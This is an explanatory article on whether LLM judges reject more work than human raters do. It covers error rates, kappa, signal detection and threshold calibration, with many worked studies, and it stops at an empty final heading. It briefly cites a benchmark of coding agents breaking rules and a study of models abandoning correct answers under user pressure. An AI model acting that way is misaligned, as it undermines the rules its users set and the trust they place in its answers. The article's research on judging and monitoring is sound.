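# Are LLM judges stricter than human raters, and can their thresholds be calibrated to fix it?

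## What does it mean for an LLM judge to be too strict?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess an output, usually one that another model wrote. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a summary, a piece of code or the log of an AI agent's actions. The judge also reads some context, such as the user's request, a reference answer or a rubric (the written criteria it should apply). Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that, of the alternatives, expert raters are expensive and hard to scale, while older automatic metrics mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text and miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good.

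LLM judges score models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning, and filter machine-written training data, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated tests, some graded by LLMs, before launching an agent and again on each change to it. LLM judges also monitor live systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that practitioners used LLM judges for 52% of 31 deployed agent systems and human checks for 74%. Some of the teams interviewed had a judge score each response and sent the doubtful ones to experts.

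The harm an overly strict judge does depends on how it is used. On a benchmark, it makes a good model look mediocre. As a data filter, it discards usable examples, and as a release check, it delays a sound product. In monitoring, it sends correct work back to the people whose workload it was supposed to reduce.

### Where the line sits

The simplest answer a judge can give is yes or no, for example on whether an article supports a summary. It can also give a score, say from 1 to 10, which becomes a verdict only once someone picks a threshold, the lowest score at which the output is accepted. Or it can answer a checklist of yes/no questions, with a pass mark as the threshold. Anthropic describes one version in which the combined score must reach a threshold and another in which every check must pass.

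A yes/no judge also has an implicit threshold, since the model and its prompt determine how much doubt turns a yes into a no. A pairwise judge, which picks the better of two answers, doesn't draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable, so it can be biased or wrong but not strict in the sense used here.

### Counting the errors

An LLM judge's strictness is relative to a standard, usually the human label, which is the accept-or-reject verdict of one or more people on the same output. Those people may be wrong, but for now we treat their labels as the truth.

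Take an invented set of 100 outputs and call the judge Judge A.

| | Judge A accepts | Judge A rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Humans reject | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Everything else follows from these four cells:

- The false rejection rate is the share of humanly acceptable outputs that the judge rejects: 21 of 70, or 30%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it accepts: 3 of 30, or 10%.
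- The acceptance gap is the judge's acceptance rate minus the human one: 52% − 70% = −18 percentage points. A negative gap means that the judge accepts less than people do.
- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label: (49 + 27) / 100 = 76%.

Readers of the research literature will need to check which verdict counts as "positive" in each paper. In many papers on oversight and safety, "positive" means a rejection or a violation, so a "false positive" is a false rejection.

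Accuracy flatters a judge, because two raters who ignored the outputs altogether would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each rater accepts, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For Judge A, chance agreement is 0.52 × 0.70 (both accept) plus 0.48 × 0.30 (both reject), or 0.508. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.508) / 0.492, or about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real judges show a similar drop from raw agreement to kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

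An LLM judge can also be too lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The model was lenient, at least item by item. It gave credit for a missing item 10.4% of the time and withheld it for a present one 0.1% of the time.

### What the acceptance gap hides

The acceptance gap is the most natural measure of strictness but also the easiest to misread. Here are Judge B's results on the same 100 outputs.

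| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Humans reject | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Judge B accepts 70 of the 100 outputs, the same number as the humans, so its gap is zero. But 42 of its verdicts are wrong. The 21 false rejections and 21 false acceptances cancel in the total. Judge B accepts 70% of the good outputs and 70% of the bad ones, so its agreement with the humans is no better than chance (kappa = 0).

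The gap also depends on what the judge happens to be judging. Prevalence is the share of unacceptable outputs in the set, 30% in both tables. Written out, the gap is

(false acceptance rate × prevalence) − (false rejection rate × (1 − prevalence)).

For Judge A that gives 0.03 − 0.21 = −0.18, as before. But if 90% of the outputs are bad and both of its error rates stay the same, the gap becomes +0.06, and the same judge looks slightly lenient. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a 10% false rejection rate and a 30% false acceptance rate. It overstates the human acceptance rate when fewer than 75% of outputs are good and understates it when more than 75% are. So any judge that makes some false rejections will tend to look stricter as the models it grades improve, even if the judge hasn't changed.

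Prevalence also distorts accuracy. When bad outputs are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how the judge treats good ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores 95% on a set with 5% bad outputs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which 8.3% of 1,000 outputs contained violations. The judge with the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) let through 43% of the violations, while the other let through 24%.

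Kappa has the same problem when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 2 outputs in 100 are bad, and a judge accepts both but rejects 2 good ones. It agrees with the humans 96% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is slightly higher, so kappa is about −0.02. This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, where the kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators was 0.85 on one type of violation but just below zero on two rare types. The two error rates are safer to report because neither depends directly on how many bad outputs the set contains, though they can still shift if the bad outputs in one set are harder to spot than those in another.

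### Two ways to reject good work

The error rates alone do not show why a judge goes wrong, so researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise.

We can model an LLM judge as giving each output an internal score for how acceptable it seems. Good outputs tend to score higher than bad ones, but the two groups overlap because some good outputs look poor and some bad ones look fine. The judge accepts every output that scores above some threshold. Good outputs below the threshold are false rejections, and bad outputs above it are false acceptances.

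Two separate quantities describe this picture. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. With H for the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, F for the false acceptance rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

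d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A positive c means that the judge's threshold is above the midpoint between the two distributions, so the judge is strict. For Judge A, H is 0.70 and F is 0.10, so d′ is about 1.81 and c is about +0.38. For Judge B, H and F are equal, so d′ is zero and the two distributions overlap completely.

Now slide Judge A's line downwards and leave the humps alone. If the humps are bell curves of equal width, its results on the same 100 outputs would be roughly these:

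| Criterion c | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Acceptance gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.38 (Judge A as it stands) | 30% | 10% | −18 points | 76% |
| 0 | 18% | 18% | −7 points | 82% |
| −0.29 | 12% | 27% | 0 | 84% |
| −0.90 | 4% | 50% | +13 points | 83% |

Each row is an operating point, a pair of error rates that the judge can have at some setting. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such points, with the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the share of good outputs accepted on the vertical axis. If a judge cannot tell good outputs from bad, its curve is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A better judge has a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where it would accept all the good outputs and none of the bad. Changing the threshold moves the judge along its curve but does not improve the curve itself.

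Judge C rejects 30% of good outputs and accepts 30% of bad ones. Its criterion is exactly zero, which puts its threshold at the midpoint, and it rejects good work because it cannot tell good from bad very well (its d′ is about 1.05). It can still look as strict as Judge A, because it has the same false rejection rate and also accepts fewer of the 100 outputs than the humans do, 58 against 70. If its threshold is lowered until it accepts 70 outputs, it will accept about 13 of the 30 bad ones, while Judge A accepts about 8 at the same acceptance rate.

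A negative acceptance gap therefore has two possible causes. Judge A's threshold is too high, which someone with human labels can correct. Judge C doesn't separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones well enough, so moving its threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. It needs better information, a clearer rubric or a more capable model. Most real judges presumably have some of both problems.

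### Does the distinction hold for real models?

An LLM judge can apparently become stricter without becoming worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either were correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. They varied the account that the recommending assistant gave of its own checking. When the judges could not see which restaurant each piece of evidence described, going from no account to a detailed one raised false rejections from 39% to 60% and cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. Discrimination, measured by d′, rose from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion moved from 0.94 to 1.59, which is stricter (the sign is reversed here because the paper counts rejection as positive). Accuracy alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the judges had become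 worse at spotting errors. The d′ figures need some caution because the judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors, so d′ depends on a few misses and on the statistical correction for rates near 100%. The rise in false rejections doesn't depend on that correction.

Evidence from other tasks points the same way. Dong and colleagues compared two small models on when an AI agent should call a tool. Averaged over the cases that needed the tool and those that did not, both models were right about 65% of the time, but one rarely called the tool and the other usually did. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options shifted language models' criterion by 0.78 on average and their d′ by only 0.16. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so describing a model as "a strict judge" is incomplete without the prompt.

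Strictness and discrimination can't be separated perfectly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) scored three models' answers to factual questions by the probability each model assigned to its own answer, and the score distributions for right and wrong answers had clearly different widths. If the same is true of judges, the simple formula for d′ will give somewhat different values at different thresholds even when the underlying ability is constant. Cacioli also found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both the criterion, and so strictness, and the measured discrimination.

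A single two-by-two table is therefore weak evidence about which problem a judge has. It gives only one point on the curve, and the rest has to be inferred by assuming a shape for the score distributions. Graded scores are much more informative because each possible cut-off has its own pair of error rates, so with enough human labels we can plot the curve directly. A judge that returns only yes or no provides far less information, and there is no score on which to set a new threshold.

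## Do LLM judges reject more than human raters do?

Some LLM judges reject far more work than people do, and others accept nearly everything. Most of the evidence comes from validation checks, in which researchers have people label a sample of outputs and compare their verdicts with the judge's before relying on it. These checks usually take up a page or an appendix in a paper about something else. Many are small, and they differ in task, prompt and judge all at once. Several report enough data to calculate how often the judge rejects work that people accept and how often it accepts work that people reject.

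### Judges that turn down good work

When two programmers change the same lines of a file, their version-control software reports a merge conflict, and a person or a tool has to resolve it by writing a combined version. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge resolutions that five conventional merge tools proposed for conflicts from open-source Java projects. People had already labelled these resolutions as desirable or not. The judge saw the conflict, the proposed resolution and the version that the developer eventually committed, and scored how well the proposal matched the developer's version in meaning. The threshold for acceptance was 0.5.

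People accepted 181 of the 292 proposals (62%). The judge accepted 117 (40%), all of which people had also accepted. It therefore falsely rejected 64 proposals and falsely accepted none, which gives a false rejection rate of 35% and an acceptance gap of −22 percentage points. Because the set included only 111 proposals that people rejected, the judge's true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%.

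Some of the 64 false rejections may be due to flawed data. In a minority of cases, the stored proposal and the stored developer version cover different stretches of code, for instance 24 lines against 2. Shen points out that such a mismatch can make the judge reject a good proposal but not accept a bad one. The judge accepted none of the bad proposals, but it later accepted four of the five resolutions written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash that failed a mechanical check for syntax errors, duplicate declarations and leftover conflict markers.

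A legal example shows a smaller gap. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations together with the National Fire Agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and was also prompted to judge whether each answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official one. Two of the researchers also rated the answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

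Of all answers, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People accepted 72% of the answers, so the false rejection rate is 10.8 / 72, or 15%, and the false acceptance rate is 0.9 / 28, or about 3%. The acceptance gap is −10 points. GPT-4o was this strict with its own answers, even though favouritism would have made it more lenient. Such favouritism is common. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did.

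Chae and colleagues explain the false rejections in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say both that the judge penalises answers that are correct but not specific enough, and that it penalises answers with more detail than a short official reply. Their worked example fits the second explanation. Someone asked where on an open-air vehicle ramp fire detectors are unnecessary. The official reply cited one likely exemption and advised asking the local fire station, while the model listed eight exemptions, including the right one. The judge rejected the list and the human raters accepted it. In both explanations, the judge seems to penalise answers for departing from the official wording.

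For a safety judge, "accept" means calling a response safe. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for models that take spoken questions, using as its judge a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fine-tuned to detect harmful compliance. Human annotators labelled 500 responses from five audio models without seeing the judge's verdicts, and called 314 safe and 186 unsafe. The judge called 43 of the safe responses unsafe and 3 of the unsafe ones safe, for a false rejection rate of 14%, a false acceptance rate of 1.6% and a gap of −8 points.

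In all 43 false rejections, the audio model refused a harmful request and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. Lin and colleagues think the judge reacted to the topic and missed the refusal. This judge may therefore make errors on this specific kind of response rather than have a general tendency to label safe responses unsafe, although its error rates would look the same either way.

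The smallest of these samples comes from a study that used an LLM to filter data. Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, needed test questions whose answers combine several database tables. They asked GPT-5 whether each database query exactly matched the meaning of its question, and told it to say yes only when confident. GPT-5 accepted 1,024 of 2,258 pairs. People then checked 15 rejected and 15 accepted pairs, and disagreed with 7 of the rejections and 2 of the acceptances.

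Those fractions are shares of the judge's verdicts, whereas the false rejection rate is a share of the outputs that people accept. The sample was also split evenly, while the filter actually accepted 45% of pairs and rejected 55%. If the samples were random, weighting the two halves by that mix gives a false rejection rate of roughly 39% and a false acceptance rate of roughly 17%. People would have accepted about 65% of the pairs, so the gap is about −19 points. With only 15 cases in each half, all of these figures could be far off.

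Singh and colleagues also checked Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared generated answers with known correct ones. They report eight false rejections and one false acceptance in 57 cases and call the judge conservative. But they also report a "precision" of 70% on the positive class and 97% on the negative class, which would mean eight false acceptances and one false rejection. They probably meant "recall", which would fit their description of the judge as conservative. If so, the judge accepted 19 of 27 correct answers and rejected 29 of 30 incorrect ones, giving a false rejection rate of 30% and a false acceptance rate of 3%.

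### Judges that wave bad work through

The older complaint about LLM judges is that they are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) credits *Judging the Judges* (Thakur and colleagues, 2024) with the observation that models are good at recognising correct answers but bad at recognising incorrect ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues set out to measure this bias on a task where mistakes are hard to find.

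Six models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix their mistakes. Human experts labelled each comment valid or invalid. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Fourteen LLMs then judged the comments. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid ones (a false rejection rate below 4%), but they typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (a false acceptance rate above 75%). More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

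Accepting most of the invalid comments barely affects the acceptance gap here, because few of the comments are invalid. A judge that rejected exactly 4% of valid comments and accepted exactly 75% of invalid ones would accept 94% of all the comments, against 92% for the human experts. If 38% of the comments had been invalid, as in the merge-conflict set, the same judge's gap would have been +26 points.

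Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, as it was stricter than the other judges. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest. It would accept about 81% of the whole set, 11 points below the experts. That gap makes it look strict even though its false acceptance rate (46.5%) is nearly three times its false rejection rate (16.2%).

Individual judges erred in both directions when Jain and colleagues used them to estimate what share of a model's comments were valid. For Qwen Coder Plus, the true share was 92.8%, and the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error by any single judge was a 17.6-point underestimate, even though the study is best known for showing that judges are lenient.

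Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto still let most invalid comments through, but it caught 30.9% of them, against 19.2% for an ordinary majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It estimated each model's share of valid comments to within 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. These errors were measured after the researchers had repaired much of the badly formatted judge output. Before the repair, 9.7% of verdicts were missing and the majority vote's worst error was 14.8 points, while the veto's error was little different. The veto is in effect a stricter threshold on the number of votes, so the researchers needed human labels to choose four as the cutoff.

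The other remedy leaves individual verdicts alone and corrects the overall rate. If g is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, a judge's acceptance rate on those outputs should be

g × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − g) × false acceptance rate.

Jain and colleagues had each of 14 models judge comments written by all 14, which gave 196 acceptance rates. They searched for the 14 values of g and 28 error rates that best reproduced those acceptance rates, using human labels for some of the models to constrain the fit. The worst error was 15.8 points without labels. It matched the minority veto's worst error with labels for one model and fell to 1.2 points with labels for five.

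That last figure, 1.2, looks a little better than it should. Fitting on five of the six labelled models leaves only one to test on, so the figure is an average of single errors, not the worst of several. The method also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the comment. Still, the result shows that even very lenient judges can yield a good estimate of the overall acceptance rate if people have labelled enough outputs, though the method doesn't identify which comments are bad.

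In a smaller and more recent study, *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people and GPT-5.4 score a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions about postponing exams. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and gave no accept-or-reject verdict, so error rates can't be computed. The judge was more generous than the people on correctness, averaging 1.44 to their 1.24, and after rounding they gave the same score on only 18 of the 43 answers. On whether the policy documents supported the answer, the averages were almost equal, at 1.67 and 1.63.

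How far GPT-5.4 scored above the human raters also depended on the answers. The deployed chatbot ran a compressed version of a small Llama model. When the researchers ran the model at full precision, the human average for correctness rose to 1.43, while GPT-5.4 averaged 1.48 over three runs, only one of which people had scored. Most of the gap had disappeared. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees more with people when answers are better, but they caution that the two set-ups differed in more than precision.

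### Same answers, opposite errors

The strict and lenient results so far come from different tasks. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found both kinds on the same task in *Damage Predicts Recovery*. They were studying how compression affects language models on financial questions, and needed a judge for numerical answers that can be written in several ways, such as 0.146 and 14.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled those 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict.

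DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to do the opposite. After weighting for how often the judges disagreed, their accuracy was similar: DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. When Ye and colleagues re-scored the whole study with Claude, scores rose by 4 to 15 points. The direction of the bias thus depended on which judge they used. Opposite errors at similar accuracy are consistent with the judges having different thresholds, though the judges could also differ in how well they distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

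Judges also disagreed about the policy assistant. Farinas and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B re-score the answers of seven models, and Gemini gave every model a higher average than Qwen did. The judges differed most on the weakest model, which received a combined score of 1.17 out of 2 from GPT-5.4, 0.96 from Gemini and 0.83 from Qwen. GPT-5.4 had already scored another weak configuration generously on correctness, so its leniency may come partly from failing to mark down poor answers.

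But the choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was strict on one task and lenient on another. It accepted about 3% of the bad answers to the statute questions. It was also one of the 14 judges of student feedback, where it must have missed at least 46.5% of the invalid comments, because no judge missed fewer. Something about the task, the prompt or the material made GPT-4o much more lenient on the feedback.

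### What separates strict judges from lenient ones?

The error rates above can also be expressed as discrimination (d′) and criterion (c), where a positive c means a strict threshold.

| Judge and task | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Acceptance gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, merge conflicts | 35% | 0% | −22 points | 3.0 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4o, statute questions | 15% | 3% | −10 points | 2.9 | +0.4 |
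| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, audio-model safety | 14% | 2% | −8 points | 3.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answers from tables | 30% | 3% | −12 points | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5, database queries | about 39% | about 17% | −19 points | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| Typical judge, student feedback | 4% | 75% | +2 points | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student feedback | 16% | 47% | −11 points | 1.1 | −0.4 |

These values of d′ and c are rough. They assume bell curves of equal width, and the merge-conflict row needs the usual small correction because a rate of exactly zero has no position on the curve. The "typical judge" row uses 96% and 25% as one judge's actual rates, although Jain and colleagues give them as limits.

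The judges in the first four rows are much better at telling good outputs from bad ones than the judges of student feedback, which may be one reason for the split. If bad outputs are easy to recognise, a judge will accept few of them even at a modest threshold, so most of its errors will be false rejections. Bad feedback is harder to recognise because the model has to work out what the student was trying to do, what the program does, and whether the diagnosis and the suggested fix are both right.

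Difficulty creates doubtful cases, but it doesn't fully explain whether a judge accepts or rejects them. GPT-5 seems to have separated good from bad database queries about as poorly as the feedback judges separated comments, yet it leaned towards rejection. Its instruction to say yes only when confident is a likely reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the typical feedback judge also have nearly the same d′, so by this rough estimate they differ mainly in their thresholds. LLM judges rarely abstain. Philipp and colleagues found that seven of their nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of clinical answers, whereas physicians abstained more often as questions got harder.

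Access to a reference answer is another possible explanation. The judges of merge conflicts, statute answers and table answers all had a correct version to compare with, and all leaned towards rejection. The feedback judges had no independent reference. Their prompt included a corrected program, but it came from the same model that had written the feedback, so a wrong diagnosis could come with a matching wrong fix. It seems plausible that a reference helps a judge notice real errors and also leads it to treat harmless differences as errors.

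Shen's paper comes closest to a comparison. It used a second judge that didn't see the developer's version and assessed only whether a resolution was reasonable given the conflicting edits. On 20 conflicts where the edits were compatible, people accepted 16 resolutions and the judge accepted 17, with one false rejection and two false acceptances. The strictness disappeared, but these conflicts were different and easier, the judge was answering a different question, and only four resolutions were bad. There are also counterexamples. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards acceptance on the financial questions even though they had known numerical answers, and so did Claude Haiku 4.5 when it marked science answers against checklists in Zhu's study.

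The strict judges often answered a narrower question than the human raters did. In the merge study, the judge decided whether a resolution matched the developer's version, while people rated whether it was desirable. A good merge can differ from the developer's, so a judge that followed its instructions could still reject a merge that people found desirable, which counts here as a false rejection. In the audio study, the fine-tuned judge looked for responses that addressed a harmful request, while the annotators labelled responses safe or unsafe. If a response refused the request but went on to discuss the topic, the judge could easily flag it while the annotators labelled it safe.

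Of these explanations, only the effect of the judge model has direct support, because three of the studies had different models judge the same outputs. Nobody varied the reference answer, the difficulty of the errors or the match between the two questions while holding the rest constant, so those explanations are inferences from comparing studies that differ in many ways.

### Is there a general tendency?

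Some current LLM judges are stricter than human raters by enough to matter, but the evidence doesn't show that LLM judges are stricter in general. In the five validations that found judges to be stricter, they rejected between 14% and about 39% of the work that people would have accepted. Newer models can be too lenient as well as older ones, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both were in 2026.

Counting papers on each side is a poor way to settle the question, partly because researchers have a reason to prefer strict judges. If a judge undercounts successes, they can call their results conservative. Shen describes every reported rate as a "conservative lower bound", and Singh and colleagues welcome a filter that errs towards discarding data. Ye and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly because it was less likely to credit borderline answers. A team that found its judge too lenient might well replace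 it before publishing. Adding cases of severe essay grading, rejected correct code and false alarms in production would lengthen the strict list without removing this kind of selection.

The results better support a narrower claim, that a judge will probably make more false rejections than false acceptances when it compares an output with a reference or applies a demanding criterion. The reverse is probably true when the judge has to find subtle flaws without help. The choice of model can reverse either tendency, so a team needs human labels on its own outputs to know whether its judge is too strict or too lenient. A proper test of whether LLM judges generally reject more than human raters do would give people and several judges the same question about the same outputs, and show the reference answer to only half of the judges.

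## When the judge is stricter, is it wrong?

The error rates so far treat the human labels as correct, so on their own they can't distinguish a judge that is too strict from raters who are too lenient. Suppose people accept 70 of 100 outputs but overlook an error in 10 of those. A flawless judge would accept only the other 60. Measured against the human labels, it would have a false rejection rate of 14%, no false acceptances and an acceptance gap of −10 points. The judges of statute answers and audio-model safety had similar results.

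Disputed cases sometimes show whether the stricter judge is wrong, but often the answer is less clear. In the audio study, the judge was wrong, because every response it falsely rejected contained a refusal.

### Why human labels can be wrong

Human raters miss errors, especially in long answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so overlooked factual errors. When raters accept faulty answers for these reasons, a judge that catches the errors will look strict.

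Human raters are also inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of answers in both orders. When the answers were of similar quality, their verdicts conflicted on about a third of the pairs. The work is also slow. Graduate-level researchers needed 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers differed clearly and 10.4 minutes when they didn't.

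Some of a judge's apparent errors come from raters who stray from their own instructions. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compared a model with people who assigned themes to passages of text. On a set of Reddit posts, inconsistent human labelling explained 66% of the cases where the model applied a theme the people had not, and 74% of the cases where it left out one they had applied. Mismatches also rose modestly over the last fifth of the documents, which may reflect rater fatigue, although nobody measured it.

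The raters' expertise also matters. The two researchers who checked the fire-safety answers had the official replies and the relevant legal documents in front of them, and Chae and colleagues argue that this made legal training unnecessary. That seems reasonable for spotting contradictions, but less obviously so for deciding whether an answer leaves out something a building owner needs to know.

### When acceptance is the thing being measured

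Even so, the judge isn't right by default. Whether a reply is helpful or a summary is clear depends largely on what raters think of it, unlike whether a date is correct. If a company wants to know which replies its customers would accept, a judge that rejects a reply for a flaw no customer minds has predicted wrongly, even if the flaw is real.

The choice of raters then becomes part of the criterion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters can reasonably disagree about how an answer's length affects its helpfulness, and that whether a remark is toxic can depend on the cultural context. A majority vote among the wrong raters and a language model's opinion are both poor standards for such questions. Human labels deserve the most deference when the criterion is people's own reaction, and the least when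 the raters didn't check a fact they could have checked.

### How much agreement can a judge reach?

Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any judge can match them. If three raters agree on 70% of outputs and split two to one on the rest, a judge that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen rater on 70% + (2/3 × 30%) = 90% of outputs. No judge can do better, so the other 10% doesn't reflect the judge's quality.

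Human raters can disagree with each other so often that no judge could agree closely with all of them. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models gave in when a user challenged a correct answer. On the 30 items that two people labelled, their kappa with each other was only 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. Most of the disagreements between judge and human were about cases where the model partly gave in.

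A judge can look better than the human raters without being better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers usually compare the judge with the median of several ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compare the raters with one another. In one set of messages describing code changes, rated on how well each message explained the reason for the change, Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa) was 0.75 between GPT-4 and the median and 0.69 among the raters. When He and colleagues instead compared each rater with the median of the others, the human figure rose to 0.78.

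Picking out the items on which raters disagreed also causes a problem, because those raters will agree poorly on them by construction and any outsider will look good by comparison. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to agree with the raters' consensus much better than the raters agreed with each other, but a human put in the judge's place showed a similar lead. Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent gain, and all three fell below the held-out human on most comparisons over whole benchmarks.

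When human raters disagree about an item, a judge's rejection of it is weak evidence that the judge is too strict, and equally weak evidence that it detects flaws people miss. Rejections of work that every rater accepted are more informative.

### The alternative annotator test

A team may only need to know whether a judge is good enough to replace one of its annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

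1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the excluded person does.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person (ρ_f) and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
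4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The result could depend on the criterion. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on aspects of colour but struggled with aspects of shape, such as asymmetry.

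Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the test is hard for any judge to pass when raters disagree a lot, and that deliberately weak raters can make a poor judge look adequate. A third weakness, for our purposes, is that the test ignores the direction of errors. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 outputs and accept 70, and the judge matches them except that it rejects 10 of the 70. Then ρ_f is 0.90 and ρ_h is 1.00. With ε at 0.2, the judge passes comfortably against all three experts, even though its false rejection rate is 14% and it makes no false acceptances. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a judge's threshold is in the right place.

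### Objective and subjective criteria

Judges match people best when there is an answer to check against. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, tested several judges on 150 answers. Each matched the human verdict on correctness more than 96% of the time, with a kappa above 0.91. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. Pairs of human experts had an average kappa of 0.801, and 27 of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or slightly better.

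Han and colleagues used kappa because correlation can completely hide a judge's strictness. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 points lower than people do still ranks the answers in the same order, so its scores correlate very well with theirs, even though it may reject many answers that they accept.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison of verifiable and subjective criteria, using the same items, judges and raters for both. Three people and five LLMs rated each answer to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met verifiable task requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation among people (0.474). The corresponding figures were only 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations, both of which the study treats as subjective. Yet on those two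 criteria the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people agreed with each other, so a second judge that confirms a rejection may only be applying the same standard as the first.

Even when judges agree closely with people on an objective criterion, they can be stricter on one type of answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), individual judges' kappas with human annotators were 0.79 to 0.81, close to human agreement. The judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply correct, but 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one.

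### The letter and the spirit

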